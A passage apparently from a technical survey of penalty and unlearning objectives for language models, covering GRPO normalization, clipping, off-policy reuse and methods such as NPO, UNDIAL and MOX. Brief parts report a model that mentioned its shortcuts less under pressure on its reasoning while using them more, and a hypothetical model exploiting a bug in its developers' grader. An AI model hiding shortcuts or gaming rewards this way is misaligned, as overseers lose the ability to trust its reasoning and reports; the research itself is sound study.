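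Punishment alone works only if the model can already produce good alternatives. In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with its step-by-step "thinking" mode turned off. Punishment alone raised its single-attempt accuracy on MATH to 94.0 percent, about what the same model scores with thinking turned on (94.5 percent), so the training evidently drew out an ability the model already had. They suggest that a variant of their method, which keeps the correct solutions but gives them a tenth of the weight, suits models with strong prior knowledge, such as the Qwen family. A developer punishing flattery can be less sure of a good result, because the most likely alternative to a flattering reply may be an honest one or may be flattery in other words that the grader doesn't recognize.

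### Normalizing rewards within a group

GRPO samples several replies to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The outcome is the reply's advantage, which multiplies its gradient. If a share q of the group flatters, the advantages are

flattering reply: −√((1 − q)/q)

other replies: √(q/(1 − q)).

When 8 of 16 replies flatter, each flattering reply gets an advantage of −1 and each of the others gets +1. When only one flatters, it gets about −3.9 and each of the others gets about +0.26. The push on an individual flattering reply therefore grows as flattery becomes rarer. Averaged over the group, the push on the flattering word's logit is √(q(1 − q)), where q is the fraction of replies in the group that flatter. In a very large group, q is close to p, the model's probability of flattering, so the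 expected push is close to √(p(1 − p)).

This still saturates, but much more slowly, roughly as NPO does on a single token with β = 0.5. At p = 0.005 the formula gives a push of 0.07, fourteen times that of the plain penalty. But real groups are small, and a group with no flattering reply has a standard deviation of zero and contributes no push. The last column of the table averages over all possible groups of 16.

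| p | Plain penalty | Square-root formula | Groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.07 | 0.019 |

Once p is well below 1 in 16, nearly every group that contains flattery contains exactly one flattering reply. The expected push is then about 3.9 times p, so it again shrinks in proportion to p, and the square-root rule describes the middle of training better than the end.

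Normalization also cancels the effect of the penalty's size. If the replies in a group differ only in whether they flatter, a penalty of 0.01 and a penalty of 100 produce the same advantages. The size matters only when the grader also scores something else, such as correctness, because the size then determines how much of the variation in reward comes from flattery.

Every token of a reply normally gets the same advantage, including the harmless ones. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects good replies. They sampled eight solutions to each mathematics problem from each of three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and kept the problems that had both correct and incorrect solutions. For each problem, they restored the original weights, took one GRPO step and measured how much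 more likely the correct solutions had become.

Some correct solutions gained very little probability, and others lost some. When the researchers set all the negative advantages to zero and repeated the step, the gains were usually much larger, so the penalties on incorrect solutions had been lowering the probability of correct ones. This resembles the likelihood displacement found earlier in DPO, and it happened even though the models had just written every reply themselves.

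The worst cases came from incorrect solutions that were nearly right, such as one that gave the correct answer in the wrong format. Such a solution shares most of its reasoning with the correct ones, so the penalty also falls on the shared reasoning. Deng and colleagues show that penalizing a token does more harm when the model's hidden vectors at that point resemble those in a correct solution. Their method, NTHR, uses the correct solutions in the group to find these tokens and reduces the penalty on them. It improved results on mathematics benchmarks for models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

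Qwen-Math-1.5B did 1.3 percent worse on average when it trained only on correct solutions, without penalties, than under ordinary GRPO. On some problems, the penalties made the correct solutions gain more. Penalizing a rare habit is still risky, because a long, accurate reply with one flattering sentence may be the only reply penalized in its group. Its accurate sentences then receive the same advantage of −3.9 as the flattering one.

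### Reusing old replies

Generating replies takes a lot of computing time, so developers often train on each batch more than once or let generation lag behind training. The model then trains on replies from an older version of itself. Suppose half the replies in a stored batch are flattering, and the developer keeps applying REINFORCE to that batch, which amounts to gradient ascent on a fixed set of replies. The push on the flattering word is 0.5 · (1 − p), where p is the current model's probability of that word. It is 0.25 when training starts at p = 0.5 and rises to almost 0.5 as p approaches zero.

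*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for whole replies. With rewards of +1 and −1, the objective on stored data is the average log-probability of the good replies minus that of the bad ones, each weighted by how often it occurs in the data. Training can raise the objective without limit by driving the probability of a single bad reply toward zero. On-policy REINFORCE avoids this problem, according to the paper, because a reply with a tiny probability is unlikely to appear in the data.

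Subtracting a constant baseline from the rewards leaves the expected gradient unchanged on fresh replies. On stored replies, Le Roux and colleagues prove that a baseline of c adds a KL term, which pulls the model toward the stored data if c is negative and pushes it away if c is positive. To guarantee stability, the baseline generally has to equal the lowest reward. If the lowest reward is −1, a reply with that reward then counts as −1 − (−1) = 0, so it is no longer penalized.

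Their algorithm, TOPR, instead gives each bad reply a weight of

min(π/μ, 1),

where π is the reply's probability under the current model and μ is its probability under the model that wrote it. Good replies keep a weight of 1, however improbable they are. In the one-word example, a batch with μ = 0.5 gives a push of 0.5 · (p/0.5) · (1 − p) = p(1 − p) once p has fallen below 0.5, so the weight restores the fade that fresh sampling would have produced. It is also very close to NPO's weight with β = 1, which is 2r/(1 + r) for the ratio r = π/π_ref. When a reply has become ten times less likely, TOPR's weight is 0.10 and NPO's is 0.18. Researchers in unlearning and in reinforcement learning have thus arrived at almost the same formula.

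The weight on bad replies has to be able to fade to zero, because Le Roux and colleagues prove that any minimum above zero leaves the objective unbounded. Clipping the weights in a related method could introduce such a minimum. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds an optional gradient-ascent term on failed solutions, weighted by how likely the current model is to write them compared with the model that wrote them. It also clips its weights to a fixed range for numerical stability. If the lower end of that range is above zero, the push on a failed solution never fades completely.

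To compare algorithms, Le Roux and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write 16 solutions to each of 7,473 grade-school mathematics problems, then trained it on this fixed collection without a KL penalty. Plain REINFORCE improved the model at first but then made it much worse, and by the end most of its solutions no longer stated an answer in the required form. DPO did fairly well, and TOPR did best. Training only on the correct solutions was also stable but gave substantially lower accuracy, so the model had learned something from the incorrect ones when they were included. TOPR worked best when correct solutions had only 10 to 20 percent of the total weight.

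Without the cap at 1, the ratio π/μ performed as well as TOPR under the default settings, which limit the size of each gradient step. When that limit was loosened and 60 percent of the data was incorrect, training with the uncapped ratio raised the model's share of bad solutions from 12 to 31 percent. A penalty therefore needs more protection than a fade at low probabilities, because a bad reply that has become much more likely since the model wrote it can produce a destructive update.

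TOPR's weight has a drawback because it depends on the probability of the whole reply. If each token of a 200-token reply becomes 5 percent less likely, the reply's ratio falls to about 0.00004 and the penalty almost disappears. This suits mathematics, where the model soon writes new solutions anyway, but it is less suitable for a long flattering reply. Small drops in the probability of ordinary words can switch off the penalty before the flattery has become much rarer.

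Some negative examples come from outside the model being trained. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, then uses them as negative examples, because earlier work had found that models learn more from near misses than from random errors. The supply of these examples doesn't shrink as the main model improves, so any weakening of the penalty must come from the loss function.

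### What clipping stops

PPO handles reused replies by clipping. Let r be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and A its advantage. PPO maximizes the smaller of r · A and clip(r) · A, where clip(r) keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. For a penalized token, the gradient is zero once r is below 1 − ε. With ε = 0.2, a common setting, the penalty stops lowering the token's probability once it falls below 80 percent of what it was when the model wrote the token.

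Within one batch, clipping removes a penalized token's gradient once its probability has fallen far enough, although updates from other tokens can still lower that probability further. A penalized token that has become more likely keeps its full gradient. If the algorithm takes only one gradient step per batch, the probability ratio r is always 1 and clipping has no effect.

Clipping limits how much a token's probability can fall in each batch, but not the total reduction over many batches. Each new batch comes from the updated model, which resets r to 1 and lets the token lose another 20 percent of its probability. Ten such rounds reduce the probability to about 11 percent of the original, and 31 rounds to a thousandth. The decline eventually slows because the model stops sampling the token. A developer who wants the behavior to remain at some level therefore can't rely on clipping.

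If the batch never changes, r never resets, so clipping limits the total change in probability. For a word that starts at a probability of 0.5, training stops lowering the probability once it falls below 0.4. PPO made little progress in the experiment with Llama 3 because most of the stored solutions quickly moved outside the permitted range.

### Events, scores and thresholds

So far the penalty has applied to an event that either happens or doesn't. Graders often return a number instead, such as a rating of how flattering a reply is. Every reply gets a rating, so the penalty can keep acting throughout training.

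In a simple model, the flattery scores of replies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and training shifts its average, m. Zero is the baseline's average, and negative scores mean replies colder than that. The developer could penalize the score itself, penalize only the part of the score above zero, or apply a fixed penalty whenever the score is above zero. The table gives the expected downward push on m from each penalty.

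| Average score m | Penalty on the score | Penalty on the part above zero | Penalty on being above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| −2 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

A penalty on a behavior's score pushes the score down with the same strength whatever the model's current average score is. Sampling new replies from the model during training doesn't change this, because a reply that scores −3 always gets a higher reward than one that scores −2. The objective is therefore non-saturating even though the training is on-policy, and it keeps pushing past the baseline, where the model begins to develop an anti-behavior. If the score has a lowest possible value, the push ends there, but that value may be past the baseline. For example, a grader may give a flattery rating of zero to curt replies.

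A penalty with a threshold weakens as fewer replies exceed the threshold. Because replies vary, half of the baseline's replies lie above a threshold at zero, so training lowers the average past the baseline until few replies exceed the threshold. A threshold at 2 would leave about 98 percent of the baseline's replies unpenalized. The yes-or-no penalty also weakens, but it is nearly as weak at m = 2 as at m = −2, because a small shift in the average at either point changes the outcome for few replies.

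Group normalization makes a score penalty harder to satisfy. Four replies with flattery scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 get the same advantages as four with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The least flattering reply gets +1.34 and the most flattering gets −1.34, even if no reader could tell them apart. The normalized push to lower the average score grows as the replies' scores become more alike. A threshold prevents this when every reply in a group scores below it, because the rewards are then identical and the advantages are zero.

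### A penalty that switches itself off

A constraint lets the developer specify an acceptable rate of the behavior instead of the size of the penalty. The penalty becomes an adjustable multiplier λ. After each step, the algorithm updates it by

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (rate − d)),

where d is the highest acceptable rate and η is a step size. The penalty grows while the behavior is too common and shrinks when the rate is below the limit. If no other reward favors the behavior, λ reaches zero and stays there, and training then exerts no pressure on the behavior in either direction.

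If another reward favors the behavior, a fixed penalty can't hold the behavior's rate at the limit, so the multiplier λ has to adjust until the penalty offsets that reward. Suppose users' approval adds 0.3 to the reward of a flattering reply. Any fixed penalty above 0.3 would eliminate the flattery, and any below 0.3 would let it spread. With a limit of 1 percent, the balance is at λ = 0.3 and a flattery rate of 1 percent. In this simple form, λ and the rate respond to each other with a delay, so they can oscillate around these values instead of settling on them.

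The penalty switches off slowly when the limit is low. With d = 0.01 and η = 0.1, a flattery rate of 50 percent raises λ by 0.049 per step, so λ reaches 0.5 in about ten steps. If the flattery then stops, λ falls by only 0.001 per step and takes 500 steps to return to zero. This delay hardly matters for a yes-or-no penalty on fresh replies, because there are no flattering replies left to penalize. It matters more when training reuses old flattering replies, because they still produce updates scaled by the remaining λ.

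The rate can also be difficult to measure. If the limit is 0.01 percent, a model exactly at the limit shows the behavior less than once on average in a batch of 8,192 replies. Changes in λ would then be mostly due to chance unless the algorithm averages over many batches.

### Text that the model only saw punished

Punishing a reply also exposes the model to the reply's content. *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) describes a model that discovers a bug in its developers' code and exploits it for a higher reward. If the developers then give the exploit the lowest possible reward, the model might memorize the bug to avoid it and later reproduce it in another context.

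To test whether such a leak is possible, Roger trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on passwords of 16 tokens drawn from an alphabet of 26. The model first learned to write random passwords after the word "regular". Roger then used DPO to train it to avoid 2,560 particular passwords in that context, repeating each one 60 times. In a final phase, the model learned to write 95 percent of these forbidden passwords after the word "reverse", while DPO continued to penalize them after "regular". The other 5 percent appeared only as text to avoid.

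After "reverse", the model came to give the tokens of these remaining passwords a probability of about 4.3 percent, which is 13 percent above the 3.8 percent expected by chance. The effect appeared consistently over eight runs. Compounded over 16 tokens, it made a typical whole password about seven times as likely as under random guessing, which succeeds less than once in 10²² attempts. The model had learned something about text it had only seen penalized, but it was still far from able to recite it.

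The conditions also favored a leak. To produce one, Roger had to freeze half of the network during the punishment phase, use the two prefixes, and reward the model for writing most of the other forbidden passwords. The effect appeared only in some Pythia models, and only when fewer than a quarter of the forbidden passwords were in the group that was never rewarded. The 13 percent figure comes from the point in the final phase when the effect was largest, although random passwords measured the same way stayed slightly below chance.

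Roger used DPO because models memorize passwords much faster with it, and expected long reinforcement learning runs to give the same result. That seems doubtful for on-policy training with a secret the model doesn't know. The model would have to guess the password before a grader could punish it, and 60 repetitions would require 60 correct guesses. In Roger's scenario, the model does find the bug during training. But once the model stopped exploiting it, on-policy training would no longer produce examples to penalize. Storing the exploit and repeatedly training against it would keep exposing the model to the bug, so the risk comes mostly from off-policy penalties.

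### Removing a reward instead of adding a penalty

If a reward caused the behavior, the developer can remove the reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to often mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the uses of the word. That is nearly 80 times as many uses per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

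OpenAI compared training outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2 percent of the datasets it examined, the reward for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned them. OpenAI had applied that reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI also found many creature words in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Earlier models had probably written some of that data, so later models could learn the rewarded habit by imitation.

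In March 2026 OpenAI retired the personality. It also removed the reward from training and filtered out training data containing creature words. The filter was necessary because removing a reward only stops training from strengthening the habit. In the formula above, b drops to zero, and without a penalty the expected change is also zero, so the habit stays at its current level. A penalty on every mention of a goblin would have reduced the habit, but it would also have discouraged mentioning goblins in answers about folklore. A word filter carries a similar risk. OpenAI's search found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also signs of the habit, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

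A penalty can also make a model report a behavior less often without reducing the behavior. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon on a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. The model mentioned its shortcuts less often, but signs of the shortcuts became more common.

GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the fix came too late for that model. Employees testing it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, immediately noticed its references to goblins, and the company added an instruction against them to the tool's prompt. The habit remained in the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the references back.

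## Objectives that aim at a chosen level

Removing a reward leaves a behavior at its current level, and a penalty can push it too low. A developer can instead choose a target level and train the model toward it. This target-anchored objective pushes a probability back up if it falls below the target, but the right target is difficult to find.

### The missing-targets problem

An unlearned model should predict what a model retrained without the forget set would predict. The loss on a forget-set example should therefore rise only to its value in the retrained model, but gradient ascent keeps raising it. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg et al., 2024) calls this the missing-targets problem. The correct final loss differs between examples, and the developer can't know it without retraining.

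In an online introduction to the work, Georgiev, Park and colleagues discuss a sentence from Harry Potter: "He made several important telephone calls and shouted a bit more". A model that had never seen the books could predict much of this sentence from other novels, so unlearning the books should hardly raise the loss on it. The loss should rise a lot on a sentence full of invented names. Suppose the loss per token starts at 0.1 on both sentences, a model retrained without the books has losses of 0.5 and 3, and each training step adds 0.1. Training should then stop after 4 steps for the first sentence and 29 for the second. The loss should also rise on some retained examples, if the model had learned to predict them partly from similar examples in the forget set.

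Georgiev and colleagues observed this when they applied SCRUB, a popular unlearning method, to a classifier of small photographs. The classifier's predictions came close to those of the retrained models at different times for different images, and for many images they then moved past them. A saturating loss would slow this overshoot but not prevent it.

Researchers retrained classifiers without the forget set and used the retrained models' logits as targets. They then trained the original classifier to minimize the squared difference between its logits and these targets, on the forget set and a small sample of the retained images. Excluding the compute needed to produce the targets, this took less than 5 percent of the compute of full retraining. Partial retraining needed more than 60 percent to do as well on the forget set. Images rarely overshot their targets, so the stopping time hardly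 mattered. The procedure is circular as a practical method because it requires the retrained model it is meant to replace, but it suggests that ordinary training can reach the baseline quickly when the targets are known.

### Removing a word and keeping the proportions

Targeted Negative Training needs no retrained model because its goal is that the unwanted word never occurs and everything else changes as little as possible. *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* defines a minimal targeted update as the distribution with the smallest KL(new ‖ original) among all those that give the unwanted words zero probability. The reverse, KL(original ‖ new), would not work here because it is infinite whenever the new distribution gives zero probability to a word that the original allows.

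Suppose the original model gives an insult a probability of 0.6 and two polite words 0.3 and 0.1. The solution takes three steps:

1. Set the insult to zero, which leaves 0, 0.3 and 0.1.
2. Add up the remaining probabilities, which gives 0.4.
3. Divide each of them by this sum, which gives 0, 0.75 and 0.25.

Both polite words become 2.5 times as likely, so one is still three times as likely as the other. The KL divergence from the original is log 2.5, or about 0.92. Splitting the probability equally between the polite words would give 1.06, and putting all of it on the likelier one would give 1.20. Five gradient-ascent steps of size 1 against the insult lead to probabilities of about 0.002 for the insult, 0.975 for the likelier polite word and 0.023 for the rarer one. The rarer polite word thus loses about three quarters of its original probability, although the training targeted only the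 insult.

At the start, cross-entropy toward this target changes the three logits in proportion to −0.6, +0.45 and +0.15. Unlikelihood training takes the same first step. Its gradient always points toward the *current* distribution with the insult removed and the rest rescaled, so it doesn't correct the polite words if they drift from their three-to-one ratio. Targeted Negative Training moves them back toward that ratio.

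In a full run, the developer has the original model write replies, then labels the unwanted tokens in them. Each training step runs this text through both the original model and the model being trained. A single pass gives the whole next-token distribution at each position, so the software can compute the target exactly. At positions without a labeled token, the target is the original model's distribution.

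The researchers tested this on a T5 model with 220 million parameters, after training it to reply to online comments. The table compares settings that cut toxic replies by at least three quarters, according to an automatic classifier. BLEU measures how closely the replies match the original model's, on a scale of 0 to 100. The gradient-ascent and unlikelihood runs also used ordinary cross-entropy on the acceptable tokens. The last row shows the variant with the lowest toxicity.

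| Training | Toxic replies | BLEU | Word repeats | Stray "??" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.2% | 100 | 16 | 4 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.8% | 13.6 | 287 | 136 |
| Unlikelihood | 1.7% | 37.1 | 23 | 1,122 |
| Targeted Negative Training | 1.0% | 60.2 | 21 | 3 |

The question marks are a clear case of collateral output, and specifying the whole distribution prevented them. The advantage was only partial when the researchers tried to stop a one-billion-parameter PaLM 2 model from inventing facts in news summaries. Targeted Negative Training kept the summaries closer to the originals while cutting invented facts by up to half, but it had difficulty reducing them further. The other two losses achieved larger reductions but produced many more garbled summaries.

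The method keeps a second model in memory, runs it at every step and needs labels for individual tokens. It can also make unlabeled bad words more likely. If the word at 0.3 is a milder insult, its target probability rises to 0.75. The developer can label that word later and repeat the procedure, and the order of removals doesn't affect the final target.

### Lowering a token without forbidding it

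A target of zero is too low for most unlearning, because a retrained model would still give the forgotten answer some probability. *UNDIAL* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a constant γ from the unwanted token's logit in the original model's prediction, then trains the model toward the resulting distribution with cross-entropy. With γ = 3, the target probabilities in the example are 0.07, 0.70 and 0.23. As γ grows, the target distribution approaches that of Targeted Negative Training.

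No single value of γ suits every token. With γ = 3, a token's odds are divided by about 20, so a memorized token with a probability of 0.999 still has a probability of 0.98 in the target. With γ = 10, that falls to 0.04, but the token that started at 0.6 falls to 0.00007. The developer therefore has to guess γ instead of when to stop training.

Dong and colleagues tested UNDIAL on passages that the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo had memorized. Their measure of how much of a passage the model reproduces started at 0.20. When UNDIAL and NPO had each roughly halved it, the models' writing was about equally good, scoring 0.67 for UNDIAL and 0.69 for NPO on a 0-to-1 scale of resemblance to human text, compared with 0.72 before. At stronger settings, UNDIAL reduced reproduction to 0.02 and still scored 0.45 for resemblance, while NPO reduced it to 0.04 and scored 0.03. UNDIAL did reduce fluency,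 as perplexity nearly quadrupled. It needs little extra computation because its targets come from the original model's predictions and never change.

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) sets a level for the margin between a forget-set token and its strongest alternatives, and allows at most a chosen fraction of the tokens to exceed it. The loss on a token is zero once its margin is low enough. The loss does not itself raise the margin again, and neither does the penalty in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, which aims to make suppressed content harder to restore.

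### Letting a helper model choose the target

Ji and colleagues criticize lowered logits as guesswork, since nobody can measure the right distribution without already having the unlearned model. ULD, the method that kept the answers about Aristotle and Hinton intact, uses a helper model to decide which tokens to lower:

new logits = original logits − α · helper logits.

Subtracting logits is equivalent to dividing probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Suppose the helper has memorized the forget set and assigns the three words probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. With α = 1, the quotients are 0.67, 6 and 2, which rescale to 0.08, 0.69 and 0.23.

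The helper consists of the first 8 of Llama-2's 32 layers plus about 20 million trainable weights, and training it took less than a third as long as NPO. In another test, Ji and colleagues removed the Harry Potter books from Mistral-7B. Average accuracy on six general benchmarks stayed at 66.9 percent, compared with 61.8 percent after NPO with a retain loss. The method requires extra computation after training, because the helper has to run whenever the model generates text.

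The helper also has to memorize facts, not just wording. Training it without paraphrases of the forget set reduced forget quality on the 10 percent TOFU task from 0.52 to about 10⁻⁹. Qin and colleagues report that they could not reproduce ULD's published results with its public code. α still determines how far the unwanted token falls, so choosing α still requires a guess about how far it should fall.

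### A preference between two distributions

For distribution preference optimization (DiPO), Qin and colleagues construct two distributions at each position. They take the model's highest logits, for example the top 5 percent, and subtract a multiple of them from the model's logits to get a "forgetting" distribution π_f, in which the tokens with those logits are less likely. Adding the same multiple gives a "memory" distribution π_m, in which those tokens are more likely. A loss modeled on DPO favors π_f over π_m on the forget set and π_m over π_f on the retain set.

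This looks like a target, but the loss doesn't stop there. Differentiating it shows that each step changes the logits in proportion to

w · (π_f − π_m),

where w starts at one half and shrinks as the preference for π_f grows. The current model affects the size of the step but not its direction. A token that has already fallen to its level in π_f therefore keeps falling, so DiPO saturates much as NPO does and is not target-anchored.

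It nevertheless did well on TOFU. On the 10 percent task, forget quality averaged 0.86 at the best epoch, compared with 0.45 for NPO with a retain loss, and model utility was slightly higher (0.57 versus 0.55). The method needs no helper or substitute answers. But when the researchers replaced its retain loss with ordinary cross-entropy, forget quality fell to 0.00003. Much of the method's success therefore depends on how the two losses interact.

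DiPO's results on MUSE's news articles were weaker. The model kept almost all the knowledge it was supposed to keep, scoring 51.5 compared with 54.3 before. But its score for knowledge it was supposed to lose fell only from 62.9 to 53.2, while a retrained model scored 33.1. On a test of whether outsiders could tell that the model had trained on the articles, where the ideal score is zero, DiPO scored 98.1 and NPO with a retain loss scored 105.8.

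### Memorizing in order to forget

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, argue that reversing the training step is the source of instability, and that reweighting it, as NPO does, can't fully cure the problem. Their method, MOX, first trains the model to memorize the forget set even better, with a KL term to keep its other predictions the same. It then moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

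θ_forget = θ_original + α · (θ_original − θ_memorized).

If memorizing raises a weight from 2.0 to 2.1, α = 4 sets it to 1.6 in the forgetting model. The memorization loss can't fall below zero, so memorization training has a natural end point. Huang and colleagues prove, under fairly strong assumptions, that this training converges without collapse. Their proof doesn't cover the forgetting model, whose weights move in the opposite direction from the original. Whether that movement produces forgetting depends on whether the network behaves roughly linearly around its original weights.

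The TOFU evidence for the argument is weak. With Llama-2-7B, MOX at α = 4 reached a forget quality of 0.063, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, compared with 0.007 for NPO and 0.014 for gradient ascent. Gradient ascent also barely changed utility, from 0.635 to 0.633, so the collapse that motivates the method didn't occur in this comparison.

The MUSE results are stronger, and they show how much depends on α.

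| Model | Verbatim recall of forgotten news | Knowledge of forgotten news | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| MOX, α = 1 | 27.7 | 29.4 | 55.6 |
| MOX, α = 2 | 18.2 | 19.8 | 55.2 |
| MOX, α = 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 54.9 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Huang and colleagues use α = 4 by default, which suits a developer who wants the articles gone. A developer who wants to match the baseline needs a value between 1 and 2, but finding that range requires a comparison with the retrained model in the second row. Trying several values is quick, since calculating five versions of the final weights took 4.7 seconds. Training takes the same computation per example as NPO, but the method holds three copies of the weights in memory, compared with NPO's two.

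### No push at all

A developer who controls the original training can avoid teaching the behavior. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) proposes SLUNG, which leaves risky tokens in the text but sets their loss to zero. The model gets no signal to write these tokens, but it still learns to use them when it predicts the harmless words that follow. Zero loss is the limiting case of a weak penalty. Another version of SLUNG applies the unlikelihood loss to the risky tokens.

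In one experiment, they fine-tuned OLMo 1B on TOFU's answers and treated the fictitious authors' names as the risky tokens.

| Training | Answers containing a name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary loss on everything | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| No loss on names | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Unlikelihood loss on names | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The untrained model often copied the name from the question. Training without any loss on names nearly eliminated the copying, because the model learned to write "she" or "he" instead. So leaving a token out of the loss doesn't keep its probability fixed, because training on the surrounding words changes it too.

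The other experiment continued OLMo's pretraining on text that included toxic Reddit posts. Both versions of SLUNG made the model better at recognizing toxic comments than ordinary training on the same posts did, and it wrote fewer toxic replies. The unlikelihood version raised perplexity on harmless Reddit text to 17.9, compared with 17.1 for the zero-loss version, even though the researchers applied the unlikelihood loss only to the most clearly toxic sentences. A saturating loss can therefore make the model worse than zero loss does at predicting harmless text that resembles the targeted text.

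Leaving risky text in the model's input is a drawback when the knowledge itself is dangerous. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) pretrained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep them from learning medicine, as a stand-in for hazardous subjects. Setting the loss on medical tokens to zero worked better when they also replaced those tokens with a placeholder. An ordinary model needed about one seven-thousandth of the compute to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with both measures.

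After the same refusal training, the model that had never seen medical words refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. The model trained with zero loss on medical words refused slightly less often than the unfiltered one. Rathi and Radford suggest that recognizing unfamiliar words is easy for a model. Both approaches require a classifier that labels individual tokens throughout the pretraining data, and neither helps with a model that already exists.

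### Wrong targets and poor estimates

A target-anchored loss trains a model toward a wrong target as reliably as toward a right one. If UNDIAL lowers the target probability of every token in the Harry Potter sentence about telephone calls, the model learns that "calls" is an unlikely word after "telephone". Training will still look stable, because the model is converging on the target the developer set. Ji and colleagues similarly warn that uniform or lowered targets can flatten ordinary linguistic information. Dong and colleagues got better results by restricting the loss to nouns or named entities, which leaves the grammar of a sentence alone. Consistency training against sycophancy also sets a wrong target when the user is correcting a mistake.

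The alternative is to estimate the baseline. Georgiev and colleagues do this with datamodels, which predict how a model's output would change without particular training examples. In the linear form they use, each training example contributes a fixed amount to the output, and

target = current output − sum of the contributions of the forget-set examples.

Suppose the classifier's score for the correct label of an image is 5. The image itself contributes 2, and two similar images in the forget set contribute 0.5 each. Subtracting all three contributions gives a target of 2, while subtracting only the image's own would give 3. In the paper's experiments, that shortcut worked for randomly chosen forget sets but did noticeably worse for sets of related images, which are more realistic.

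Training toward these estimates produced classifiers close to the retrained ones, though the match was worse for some retained images. The researchers produced the estimates by training between 1,000 and 40,000 classifiers on random parts of the data. They leave this training out of their compute comparison because one set of datamodels can serve many forgetting requests. A much faster estimator also worked, but the unlearning was worse. All of these experiments used image classifiers. For a large language model, training even a thousand copies would take far more compute than the single retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid.

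## Whether suppressed content is easily restored

A model that has stopped writing something may start again after a little more training. Even rounding its weights to save memory can bring forgotten facts back. This ease of recovery is the strongest argument against saturating losses, because their gradient fades once an answer becomes rare, and training may therefore suppress the answer only shallowly. There is good evidence that shallow suppression is easy to reverse, but much weaker evidence that saturation causes it, because content suppressed with non-saturating losses often comes back just as easily.

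### The margin cliff

*Crossing the Margin Cliff* uses the margin introduced earlier to measure how deeply a model has suppressed an answer. The margin is the log-probability of the correct token minus that of its strongest competitor, so it is positive when the correct token is the model's most likely token. If the correct token has a probability of 0.1 and its strongest competitor has 0.4, the margin is log 0.25, or about −1.4. The researchers measure the margin at the position in each answer where the model's prediction has the highest entropy, then average over the forget set. Averaging over all positions would mostly reflect words that even a model trained without the forget set predicts confidently.

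One paper compared 14 unlearning methods with retrained models on the 10 percent TOFU task, using Llama 3 models with one, three and eight billion parameters. At the smallest size, the retrained model's margin was −4.01, meaning the correct token was typically about 1/55 as likely as its strongest competitor. The margin was −2.03 after NPO, or about 1/8 as likely, and −0.59 after SimNPO, or more than half as likely. The unlearned model's margin was above the retrained model's in 41 of the 42 combinations of method and size, a pattern the paper calls the margin cliff. The exception was GradDiff at the largest size, where the model's general abilities had collapsed.

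The researchers then trained each unlearned model briefly on a small sample of the forget set and tested it on the remaining forgotten questions. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The average score at the smallest size was 0.41. Models with higher margins tended to score higher, with a correlation of about 0.64 across the 14 methods.

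Part of this correlation may exist because some of the models had hardly forgotten anything. CRNPO, a variant of NPO, had the highest score after the extra training (0.58), but it already averaged 0.89 out of 1 on four measures of remembered content beforehand. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing models with nearly the same accuracy on the forgotten questions. Less of the forgotten content came back when the researchers added their own technique, which involves the minor components of a model's internal representations. Models that appear to have forgotten equally well can therefore differ in how much returns.

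ROUGE-L also gives credit for matching wording. The correct answer to one TOFU question is "The author's full name is Hsiao Yun-Hwa." The same sentence with a wrong name would share five of its seven words. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* gives no score for the retrained model after the same extra training, so it is unclear how much of the 0.41 reflects recovered facts.

### The balance between forgetting and retaining

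In the paper's explanation, the gradient of a saturating forget loss shrinks until it balances the steady gradient of the retain loss, as described earlier. The two losses conflict because the forget and retain texts overlap. In TOFU, 44 percent of the distinct two-word sequences in the forget set also occur in the retain set, so training on the retained biographies raises the probability of some wording that the forget loss suppresses. If this explanation is right, training for longer wouldn't help, because the gradients already cancel.

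The paper's theorem rests on a simple inequality. If the correct token has probability p, no other token can have more than 1 − p, so

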